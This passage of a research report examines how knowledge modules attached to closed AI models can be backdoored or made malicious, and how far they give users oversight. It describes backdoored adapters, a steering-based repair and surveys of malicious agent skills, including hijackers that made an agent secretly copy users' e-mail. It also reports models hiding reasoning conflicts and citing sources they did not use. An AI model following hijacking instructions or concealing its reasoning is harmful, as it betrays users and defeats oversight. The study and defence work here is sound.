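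Lelle also tested a statistic computed from the weights alone. It separated the adapters perfectly on the small Qwen model for which Lelle had developed it, but scored only 0.65 on a larger Qwen model, where random differences between training runs affected it more than the poisoning did. The behavioural test worked without adjustment on the larger model and on a small Llama model, so it is more useful for a deployer who downloads adapters for several models.

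The samples are small. The weight test on the larger Qwen model covered 23 adapters, only four of them clean. Four clean adapters are too few to establish whether the false alarm rate is as low as 1%, and even that rate would wrongly flag thousands of files on public hubs, which hold hundreds of thousands of adapters.

### Repairing a suspect adapter

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tried to make a suspect adapter safe without knowing its trigger. They studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their method runs a set of harmful and harmless requests through the model and computes a "refusal direction" at each layer:

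r = average of h for harmful requests − average of h for harmless requests

Here h is the internal vector the model computes at that layer. A clean adapter changed this direction moderately, while all five kinds of backdoor changed it much more. The repair pushes the vectors back as the model runs:

h′ = h + 1.1 · b + 0.6 · o

The vector b points in the refusal direction of the original model, which the deployer trusts. The vector o points along the component of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b. Both vectors have length 1, and the method applies the correction in the last eight layers.

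The table compares this repair with three older ones. The first five columns of figures show the average attack success rate across the five backdoors, and the last shows accuracy on school maths problems before and after this repair.

| Model | No repair | Retraining | Pruning | CROW | LoRA-Patch | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 74.6% | 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% |
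| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% |

The older repairs made almost no difference. The new one takes less than 20 seconds to prepare and reduces accuracy only slightly, but the trigger still works in at least two out of five attempts. A deployer with good reason to suspect an adapter should discard it.

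The method may also be of little use for knowledge modules, because a backdoor that makes a card write a false date or praise a company need not affect how the model refuses harmful requests. Huo and colleagues did not test such backdoors.

Results from one model are a poor guide to another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran a range of attacks and defences under the same conditions. Some attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were much less effective on modern ones, and one attack, reported as nearly perfect in earlier work, failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that training on only harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so even an adapter from a well-meaning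 author can make a model less safe.

### From a compromised small model to a closed one

All of these experiments used open models, and none connected a compromised small model to a closed one. There seems to be no published measurement of how much influence would pass between them. As with retrieval poisoning, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of three probabilities: that the small model writes the false statement, that any selectors let it through and that the closed model adopts it. Existing studies give rough estimates of the first and last. The medical adapter of Dong and colleagues wrote the attacker's recommendation in at least 92.5% of triggered cases. In the PopQA experiment on knowledge conflicts, GPT-5.5 adopted a false sentence 98% of the time when it stood alone, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. Without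 a selector, the product is about 91% when the sentence stands alone and about 5% with that instruction.

These figures come from different models and questions, so they show only how wide the range is. Achieving the lower figure also means losing most of the card's genuine corrections.

The closed model would offer some protection, since it keeps its own safety training even if the small model no longer refuses harmful requests. A false fact would probably get past it more easily than a harmful request. A deployer who records the small model's output can trace a bad answer to the card and remove that card.

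### Skills as a mass market

Skills are now by far the more widely distributed kind of module. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, counted more than 30,000 skills on the marketplace ClawHub and 546,000 on SkillsMP in March 2026. A few months later, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, reported over 64,000 and 1.6 million.

A skill should be easier to check than a card because its instructions are in plain language. But the agent follows them, and may run the accompanying scripts, with the user's permissions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. People accept the whole package at once, usually without reading it, and the agent may not ask again.

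An overlapping team looked for proven malice in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Together with the study by Wang and colleagues, this makes three large surveys of public skills:

| Study | Skills examined | How the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 from two marketplaces | Automatic scan for 14 risky patterns | 26.1% with at least one "vulnerability" |
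| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 from the same two | Scan, test run, then review by two people | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| Wang and colleagues, spring 2026 | 150,108 from seven registries | Scan with rules and a language model, then manual review | 620 flagged, 400 malicious (0.27%) |

The studies counted different things, so their percentages do not show that malicious skills fell from a quarter of the total to almost nothing and then nearly doubled.

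### What each survey counted

The December survey counted three things as a "vulnerability", which its scanner could not distinguish: deliberate malice, careless programming and patterns that could be dangerous if misused. A skill could count as vulnerable if it did not specify exact versions of the software it depends on. Legitimate security-testing tools could also count, and the rate among such tools was 67.4%. The survey reported that 5.2% of skills had patterns that strongly suggest malice, but the researchers did not run the skills to confirm these cases.

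The scanner's errors are a smaller problem than this definition. In a hand-checked sample, 86.7% of its alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real cases. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the corrected share would be 27.4% (26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825), close to the uncorrected 26.1% because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out.

The January study required proof that a skill was malicious. An initial scan reduced the 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, which the researchers ran in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. Sending these to an outside address, for example, was evidence of theft. The tests produced 762 suspicious cases, and two reviewers confirmed 157. The marketplace operators removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

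This method misses skills that don't misbehave within each 60-second run. The researchers therefore examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand. They classed 1.9% as missed attacks and 4.9% as legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained triggers that the test had not activated. If 1.9% of all the unconfirmed candidates were missed attacks, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, and the rate would rise to 0.24%. If every skill with a dormant trigger were also malicious, the rate would be about 4%. That is unlikely, because a dormant trigger doesn't prove malice, but the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between 0.16% and 0.27%.

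A single publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). These skills imitated well-known brands using a common template. Without this publisher, the rate would be 0.07%, so one publisher can double a survey's result by uploading a batch of skills.

Wang and colleagues covered more marketplaces, removed duplicates and had people judge each flagged skill, without requiring a test run. At the time of writing, they were still waiting for the marketplaces to confirm the 400 cases. In a prepared test, their scanner had wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms among 150,108 skills, but it raised 220. A prepared test can therefore be a poor guide to how a scanner performs on a marketplace. Nobody knows how many malicious skills this scanner missed.

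Wang and colleagues also tried to repeat the January study. They could still obtain only 57 of the 157 malicious skills, and the published detection program found six of those. They don't explain the difference. The servers the skills contacted may have since disappeared, leaving no theft to observe.

### Malicious text is harder to detect than malicious code

Most of the confirmed malicious skills steal data, so they are closer to ordinary malware than to a corrupted source of knowledge. In the January study, Liu and colleagues classed 110 of the 157 as data thieves and 16 as "agent hijackers", which mainly use instructions to change what the agent does. One hijacker made an agent send a hidden copy of every e-mail to an outside address without telling the user. Another posed as a tool for making AI more truthful, which would obviously appeal to users who want a module to correct a closed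 model's errors.

Across all 157 skills, 84.2% of the problems were in the instruction files and only 8.5% were in program code, where scanners built for software mainly look.

Guo and colleagues compared 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Most of the malicious skills came from the researchers' own pipeline, which kept a skill only if it misbehaved in a test run. The best tool designed for skills found 98.4% of those with malicious code but did far worse on those that relied on instructions. Some general-purpose tools were unusable, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

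The results depended heavily on the test samples. The collection included 703 malicious skills found on public sites, 81% of them from two accounts. When Guo and colleagues tested the tools only on these, the antivirus service VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, and its detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between samples. Surveys that rely on scanners therefore probably undercount skills that mislead an agent with text alone, the kind most like a malicious knowledge card.

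These counts don't measure how many people were harmed, because a malicious skill may have no users or a great many. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that the security company Zenity Labs had found copies of existing skills to which attackers later added password-stealing code. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of victims can't be read from that figure either, since one person or program can download a skill many times.

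### A skill that changed after review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR announced an experiment on how people decide which skills to trust. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR published a fake skill through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner the firm tried marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed what the skill led agents to do. By its own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. It collected only the user's e-mail address.

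AIR has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a firewall that checks skills and plugins for AI agents. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) described its funding in September. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) presents it as the firm's claim.

Some of AIR's account has outside support. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the public record on GitHub, including the skill file and its review, and identified which statements rest on AIR's word alone. The main lesson, which does not depend on the number of agents, is that a review covers a skill at one moment, while users may run it for months.

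### Comparing the remedies

A signature on a module, like one on a document, identifies the author but doesn't show that the author is honest. It is mainly useful after a malicious module is discovered, because the hub can then find everything else from the same author. This would have helped with the publisher of the 85 brand imitations, provided that opening a new account under another name was difficult. For this reason, Dong and colleagues recommend traceable identities for models, training data and adapters. For weights, they also mention proof-of-learning, a technique for showing that a model came from the stated training process. This would provide more information about a knowledge card than a signature does.

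Pinning a module's version keeps the agent on the reviewed copy until the deployer approves a new one. This guards against skills that turn malicious in an update, like the ones Zenity Labs found, but the deployer also has to approve genuine repairs by hand. Pinning works best for self-contained modules, such as a card's weights or a skill made up only of instructions, because anything a module depends on outside its package can still change. The software that enforces pinning can also fail. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports a flaw that defeated version pinning for plugins in four major coding agents and that users can correct only by updating the agent.

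Repeated review can catch changes that fixing a skill's version does not cover, even when nobody has edited the skill. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that example web addresses in hundreds of skills led to scam pages. Repeated review takes a lot of work, however. If the scanner of Wang and colleagues flagged skills on SkillsMP at the same rate as in their survey, one pass over 1.6 million skills would leave about 6,600 for people to examine. Review also cannot be the only safeguard, because Wang and colleagues found 262 of their 400 malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to run security checks.

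A sandbox, a closed-off environment that also helps against prompt injection, limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack. How much it helps depends on the module's job. A knowledge card only needs to read a question and write a passage, so a deployer can run it without access to the network or private files. An e-mail skill needs to send e-mail, and a sandbox that allows this may also let it send a hidden copy. A sandbox does not stop either module from passing false text to the closed model.

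Reputation is the weakest of these remedies if it means popularity. GitHub stars and the reputation of open-source software gave no warning in AIR's experiment, and the backdoored adapters of Dong and colleagues could have earned good ratings by answering well whenever the trigger was absent. A known author's long record of work is better evidence, because it takes years to build and the author would lose it if someone discovered an attack. But it doesn't help if an attacker takes over the author's account.

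The most effective defense against malicious skills is probably to use a fixed version that someone has read in full, give it only the permissions its task requires, and review each update before installing it. Most skills are short enough to read in full. Nobody can read a card that way, so its author and training data matter more. A deployer with suitable documents can avoid most of the problem by training the card in-house or letting a retriever use the documents directly.

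## Whether modules give users meaningful oversight

A module stays safe only if someone reads, tests and updates it, and that person may not be the one who relies on the answers. This matters for the claim that users gain oversight of a closed model by attaching their own facts or advice to it. That claim is easy to overstate because customisation, influence and oversight are different.

Customisation adapts a system to someone's wishes. The advisor that learned to prompt GPT-4o mini for ten-word reviews customised it for a reader who likes short reviews. Influence means that a person's actions change the output, whether or not they should. An attacker who plants a false passage in the library's corpus has a lot of influence over the chatbot. Oversight is the ability to see what shapes the output, judge it, and change or stop it. A reader who sets the chatbot to a friendlier tone has customised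 it but gained no oversight.

### What oversight requires

One philosophical account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that it is not enough for a person to be present. Someone can press a button whenever a light goes on without understanding why, or control one part of a process while the parts that matter most lie elsewhere. They propose two necessary conditions:

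- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would be different too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Their example of failed tracking is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its usual photographs, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

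In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions an individual overseer must meet for oversight to be effective, which they treat as a synonym for "meaningful". The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference, which rules out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does nothing. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide and follow through, which a bored or exhausted person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks. Overseers can meet these conditions to different degrees, and a library chatbot requires a lower standard than a medical one.

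The two accounts can disagree about the same system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons the system has to track, so a designer, an employer or a legislator could be the human in control, while Sterz and colleagues assess one particular person. A module might therefore put a closed model under somebody's control without giving the user any oversight.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

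The European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into law for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
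- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

Sterz and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this list does not mention the system's input, and the current text still doesn't. Someone overseeing a closed model with a knowledge module needs to understand the input above all, because the module works entirely through it. A product that displayed the module's text would give overseers information that Article 14 does not explicitly require.

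The article, titled "Human oversight", protects the role of people whom an organisation assigns to oversee a system, such as a recruiter who uses a screening program, but gives no similar powers to the job applicant. It also covers only high-risk systems, so it would not normally apply to a library chatbot.

The oversight requirement also does not apply to anyone yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timetable updated on 21 October 2026, an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest,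 so companies have little official guidance on what effective oversight means in practice.

### An argument in five premises

The case for modules as a form of oversight can be set out as follows:

1. The user can see what the module supplies.
2. The closed model's answer depends on that text in a predictable way.
3. The user can judge the text.
4. The user can change or remove the module.
5. The module is independent of the provider and of attackers.

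If all five premises hold, the user has epistemic access to part of what shapes the answer and causal power over that part. Oversight would still have gaps, because the premises do not cover self-control or fitting intentions and apply only to the part of an answer that comes from the module.

### Seeing what the module supplies

A deployer can show the retrieved passage, the card's statement or the advisor's suggestion next to the answer, and anyone who can read can follow it.

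Most products show links to sources, but few people open them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview (Google's AI summary), people clicked on a source it cited in only about 1% of visits. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one).

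The 1% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers recorded at most three sources per summary and collected the pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Many searches also need no checking, and the data cannot show whether someone read a source's name or preview without clicking.

In a smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system, but mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

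People report more checking than these figures suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time but not always, 1.4% said they always checked, and 3.9% said they never did. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The surveys and the browsing data may both be right, because someone who checks one answer a month could truthfully report checking in either survey and still ignore nearly every source.

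Whether this matters for responsibility is already disputed. Google has argued in a legal case that people can check false AI-generated claims against the source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. The browsing data suggest that being able to check sources protects few people if it requires a click each time.

Better design could help users check answers. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts linked to specific claims over a list of links, because excerpts take less effort to check. A deployer who runs a module already has the exact text and could display it without sending the user to another site.

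### Whether the answer depends on the text

Closed models usually adopt a statement that appears alone in their context, which is the best evidence that users can steer them predictably. But the rate varies with conditions users seldom know about, such as the model's familiarity with the subject.

A citation does not show that the model used the cited source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model used. A model may answer from parametric knowledge and then attach a passage that happens to agree.

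Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. A small open model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still among the five passages.

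The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct answers did no better. The test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which slightly overstates what the test shows. Matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but that doesn't prove the original citation was unfaithful, and a citation that stays in place may be unfaithful too. Much higher figures also need care. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that models attach up to 57% of citations after the fact. In one variant of their own test, Khan and Bhuyan measured rates of 79% to 90%, but the models had cited the same passages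 in 100% of cases before any change, so those rates don't measure the effect of the added words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it with a relevant and an irrelevant document, swapped internal values between the two runs and observed which swaps changed its tendency to cite. The decision relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, for example "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The part of the computation that produced the answer was not among the most decisive. The model can therefore arrive at a citation by a separate route from the answer. Nobody outside the providers can repeat this on GPT-6 or Claude, so it is uncertain how far it applies to them.

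Users of a closed model can instead test the effect of a document d on a claim c by removing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for this:

CAS(d, c) = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

Suppose a closed model recommends a certain drug in 18 of 20 answers when it is given the module's passage and in 6 of 20 when it is not. The score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With so few answers, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.36 and 0.84, but the passage clearly affects the recommendation.

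A score near zero is ambiguous because the model may have used the passage even if it would have known the answer without it. An overseer can often learn more by changing the passage in a test copy, for instance by altering a dose, and seeing whether the answer changes with it. This shows whether a future correction would work. The test needs only text access, but few ordinary users would run 40 queries to check one answer.

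### Judging the text

Users can more easily spot errors in a module when its text is short and covers a subject they know well. A librarian, for example, can tell at once that a renewal rule is out of date. The evidence on whether people without such knowledge can spot errors is discouraging.

In Warren and colleagues' main experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. They rated correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones at 3.63. Labels showing the chatbot's confidence or its sources had only small effects. People were more sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. Participants could not open the sources, so the experiment tested their first impressions rather than their ability to check the answers.

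In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them. They could check its answers using a button that opened a Google search or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Whether participants checked depended more on the person than on the answer, and some always checked while others never did.

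People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. One likely reason is that the researchers had taken each wrong answer from common misleading search results, so people who searched could easily have found support for it. A user who checks a module against the web runs the same risk if both contain the same error.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis. An advisor that learns to give users the style they like could therefore weaken oversight by making them less critical.

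The people who trust chatbots most may also need protection most. Yazan and colleagues found that prior trust was one of the main influences on checking, and the Reuters Institute reported in 2026 that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news. The sources that chatbots cite may be of little help. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, and a detection program classified about 16% of the unique sources they cited as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate, but readers have more difficulty finding out who is responsible for it.

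Users can judge a module once instead of judging every answer, or they can rely on a professional body that reviews it for thousands of users. Either is much more realistic than expecting everyone to check sources. But relying on a professional body makes that body the overseer, and users then need a reason to trust it.

### Changing or removing the module

Removal is where modules do best, because a deployer can delete a false document without retraining anything or asking the provider for permission.

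The user may not have the same power. In most products, the deployer chooses the module, and the user may not know that it exists. If a user adds a better source, the model may ignore it, because providers train their models to put the deployer's instructions above the user's. A button for adding "your own sources" would then be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

Users can still reject the answer or use another product. Under Article 14, this is a form of control, and in some ways it is stronger than editing a module because it works against every kind of error. But it comes too late for someone who has already believed the answer. Sterz and colleagues describe research on anchoring, in which people who start by seeing a system's output pay more attention to information that agrees with it. They suggest that overseers form their own view before seeing the output.

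Removing a module, even a biased one, also leaves the user with the closed model's own answer, which may be worse and isn't necessarily neutral.

### Independence from the provider and from attackers

A user can run a small model or a document store on their own computer, keep it when a provider retires a model, and use it with a competitor's model. The provider does not control what the module contains. If the module and the closed model give conflicting answers, the user has a warning that one of them is wrong.

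Disagreement between the module and the closed model can warn users of an error, but how useful the warning is depends on whether both make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. If the module learned from the same texts as the closed model, or from the closed model itself, both could be wrong on as many as 10%, and the user would get no warning on those questions. *BLADE* and *Matryoshka* both have this overlap in training, since their small models learned partly from the output of OpenAI's models.

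Even an independent module loses much of its value as a second opinion once its text enters the context, because the closed model tends to repeat it and the user then sees only one answer. Asking the closed model first without the module and then with it would preserve any disagreement and show what the module changed.

A module's independence from attackers depends on how carefully someone has vetted it and its sources. A user who installs a stranger's skill relies on an unknown author instead of a large company for its content. The provider still decides how its model treats the module's text, so only the module's content is independent of the provider, not its effect.

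### A clinician with a vetted medical module

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a closed model whether two drugs are safe together, and the product displays the relevant passage from a corpus of prescribing guidance that the hospital's pharmacists maintain. Conditions for oversight are about as favourable here as they get, because the doctor has the training to judge the passage, the pharmacists can correct it, and the hospital controls who can edit the corpus.

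The weakest point is whether the model's answer depends on the text it cites. Van Dort and Heuss describe a system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The patient is safe in this case, but if the pharmacists later revise the guidance, the model may keep giving the old answer, perhaps with a citation to the new document. The hospital should therefore test whether changing the guidance changes the answers, and the doctor should read the cited passage rather than just check that there is one.

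Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such situations to flying. A pilot has a duty to check the aircraft's systems before relying on them but also depends on engineers and inspectors, who share the responsibility. They add that designers should make such checks possible. In the hospital, the doctor and the pharmacists divide oversight in a similar way, with the doctor judging the individual case and the pharmacists judging the module.

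Experts can still face time pressure, which Sterz and colleagues list as a threat to both knowledge and causal power. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could consult other sources. Checking helped, but the participants were still less accurate than people who had no AI. They were not clinicians using a vetted module, so the result is a reason to test that case but doesn't predict the outcome.

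### An employee whose employer chose the module

A recruiter uses a closed model to screen applications, and the employer has attached a module that describes a good candidate. The recruiter suspects that the module disadvantages older applicants. The employer can see the module, change it and predict roughly what it will do, so most of the five premises hold for the employer, but none may hold for the recruiter.

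The system could still be under meaningful human control on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, since it may track the employer's reasons. They compare systems that fail the tracing condition to a manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons. The comparison also fits the recruiter fairly well if the module steers the shortlist without their knowledge.

Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a human resources manager must both choose the best candidates and prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people whom the system rated lower. Requiring a written justification for every override can make this worse, because an employee may accept a doubtful result to avoid writing one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need to feel that their contribution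 matters.

The recruiter would gain real oversight if they could read the module, compare rankings with and without it, and override a ranking without penalty. From December 2027, the AI Act should help with overriding. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act also requires organisations to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether the recruiter can question the employer's module will depend mainly on how the employer interprets "authority".

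### A user whose module confirms a false belief

Suppose a user who believes that a herbal remedy can replace their blood pressure medicine installs a module made by people who agree. The module works perfectly by the standards of customisation, since the user can read its text, the model follows it, and the user can remove it at any time. It is also independent of the provider, and its makers are sincere.

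The only premise that fails is that users can judge the text, and they have no way of noticing that it fails. Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that people often don't check results that confirm what they already believe. They also cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

The tracking condition explains what is wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, and applied to this case it has two parts:

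- If the remedy worked, the system would report that it works.
- If the remedy did not work, the system would not report that it works.

The module meets the first requirement, since the system follows the user's wishes closely, but it fails the second because its text would be the same whatever the facts were. The user may sincerely want to stay healthy, which would satisfy Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions, and still lack the knowledge to oversee the system.

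This case also shows a drawback of independence. The closed model's own answer would probably have included a warning against stopping the medicine, and the module can suppress it. A deployer could show that answer alongside the customised one, so that users can see the disagreement and still choose for themselves. Blocking such modules would protect more people, but it would let the provider or deployer decide which beliefs are false.

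### What a module cannot reach

A module cannot change the closed model's weights, so when the retriever finds nothing relevant, the model answers from the knowledge stored in those weights, often with no notice to the user. Habits from training, such as agreeing too readily, also remain and may affect how the model uses the module's text.

Users also cannot inspect most of the model's reasoning. Some models identify a conflict with a document while reasoning but do not mention it in the answer, so a user who sees only the answer would conclude that the model had found no conflict. The provider may also apply instructions or safeguards that the user never sees, or pass a request to a different model.

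A provider can suddenly alter a module's effect by changing its system, for instance if the updated model contains more information than the module's source. Ouyang and Narechania warn that their findings describe systems as they were in July 2025 and that updates may change how those systems handle references. Yazan and colleagues had to monitor Google's AI summaries throughout their experiment because the format changed so often.

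Users can detect some changes by repeating a fixed set of questions. If an update changes the answers to 5% of questions, a set of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Since answers also vary by chance, users need to ask each question several times. Even if this test reliably detects changes, users cannot see what the provider did or undo it.

### Open weights, audits and provider settings

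Other arrangements reach some of these places. The table compares what each can offer at best.

| Kind of oversight | Knowledge module | Open weights | Outside audit | Provider-run settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact for one question | Yes | Yes, with added text | No | Rarely |
| Examine how the model produced an answer | No | Yes, with expertise | Only with the provider's help | Only what the provider shows |
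| Keep the model from changing | No | Yes | No | As long as the provider allows |
| Find patterns across many questions | No | Yes, by testing | Yes | No |
| Change behaviour when no module text applies | No | Yes, by retraining | Only through pressure or law | Within set limits |

Open weights offer the deepest access. They allowed Van Dort and Heuss to locate the parts of Llama that affect citations. Strengthening these parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations in one test, with little effect on the answers. No module allows this kind of adjustment. An owner of open weights can also keep the same version for years. The main limitation is that very few people can use such access. Most users have to rely on independent researchers to examine the model for them, and even researchers find it hard to tell from the weights whether a model has a backdoor.

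Outside audits find problems that no individual could notice. *Synthetic Sources?* compared hundreds of questions and found that AI-generated sources are more common on environmental issues than in politics or health, which a person asking about one environmental issue could not tell. Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references and found that their quality differed considerably between systems. Both audits needed only the ordinary public interface. An auditor with internal access could also examine training, hidden instructions and updates. But auditors depend on customers, regulators or the provider to act on their findings, which go out of date when the model changes.

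Provider-run settings can act on the model itself. A provider can let deployers switch off reasoning, and it can train an adapter for them. It could also offer a version of a model that stays unchanged, or a record of every change. It can also display a confidence estimate drawn from internal information that outsiders lack. These displays need careful design because people interpret them differently. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

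A provider can withdraw settings, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning, but users would still have their own modules. A legal duty could make settings more dependable. Article 14 allows for both approaches, since oversight measures may be built into a system or left to the organisation that uses it. For high-risk uses, it would be sensible to require providers to give notice of model updates and keep the old version available for a period, so that the people responsible for a module can test it before the change affects a patient or a job applicant.
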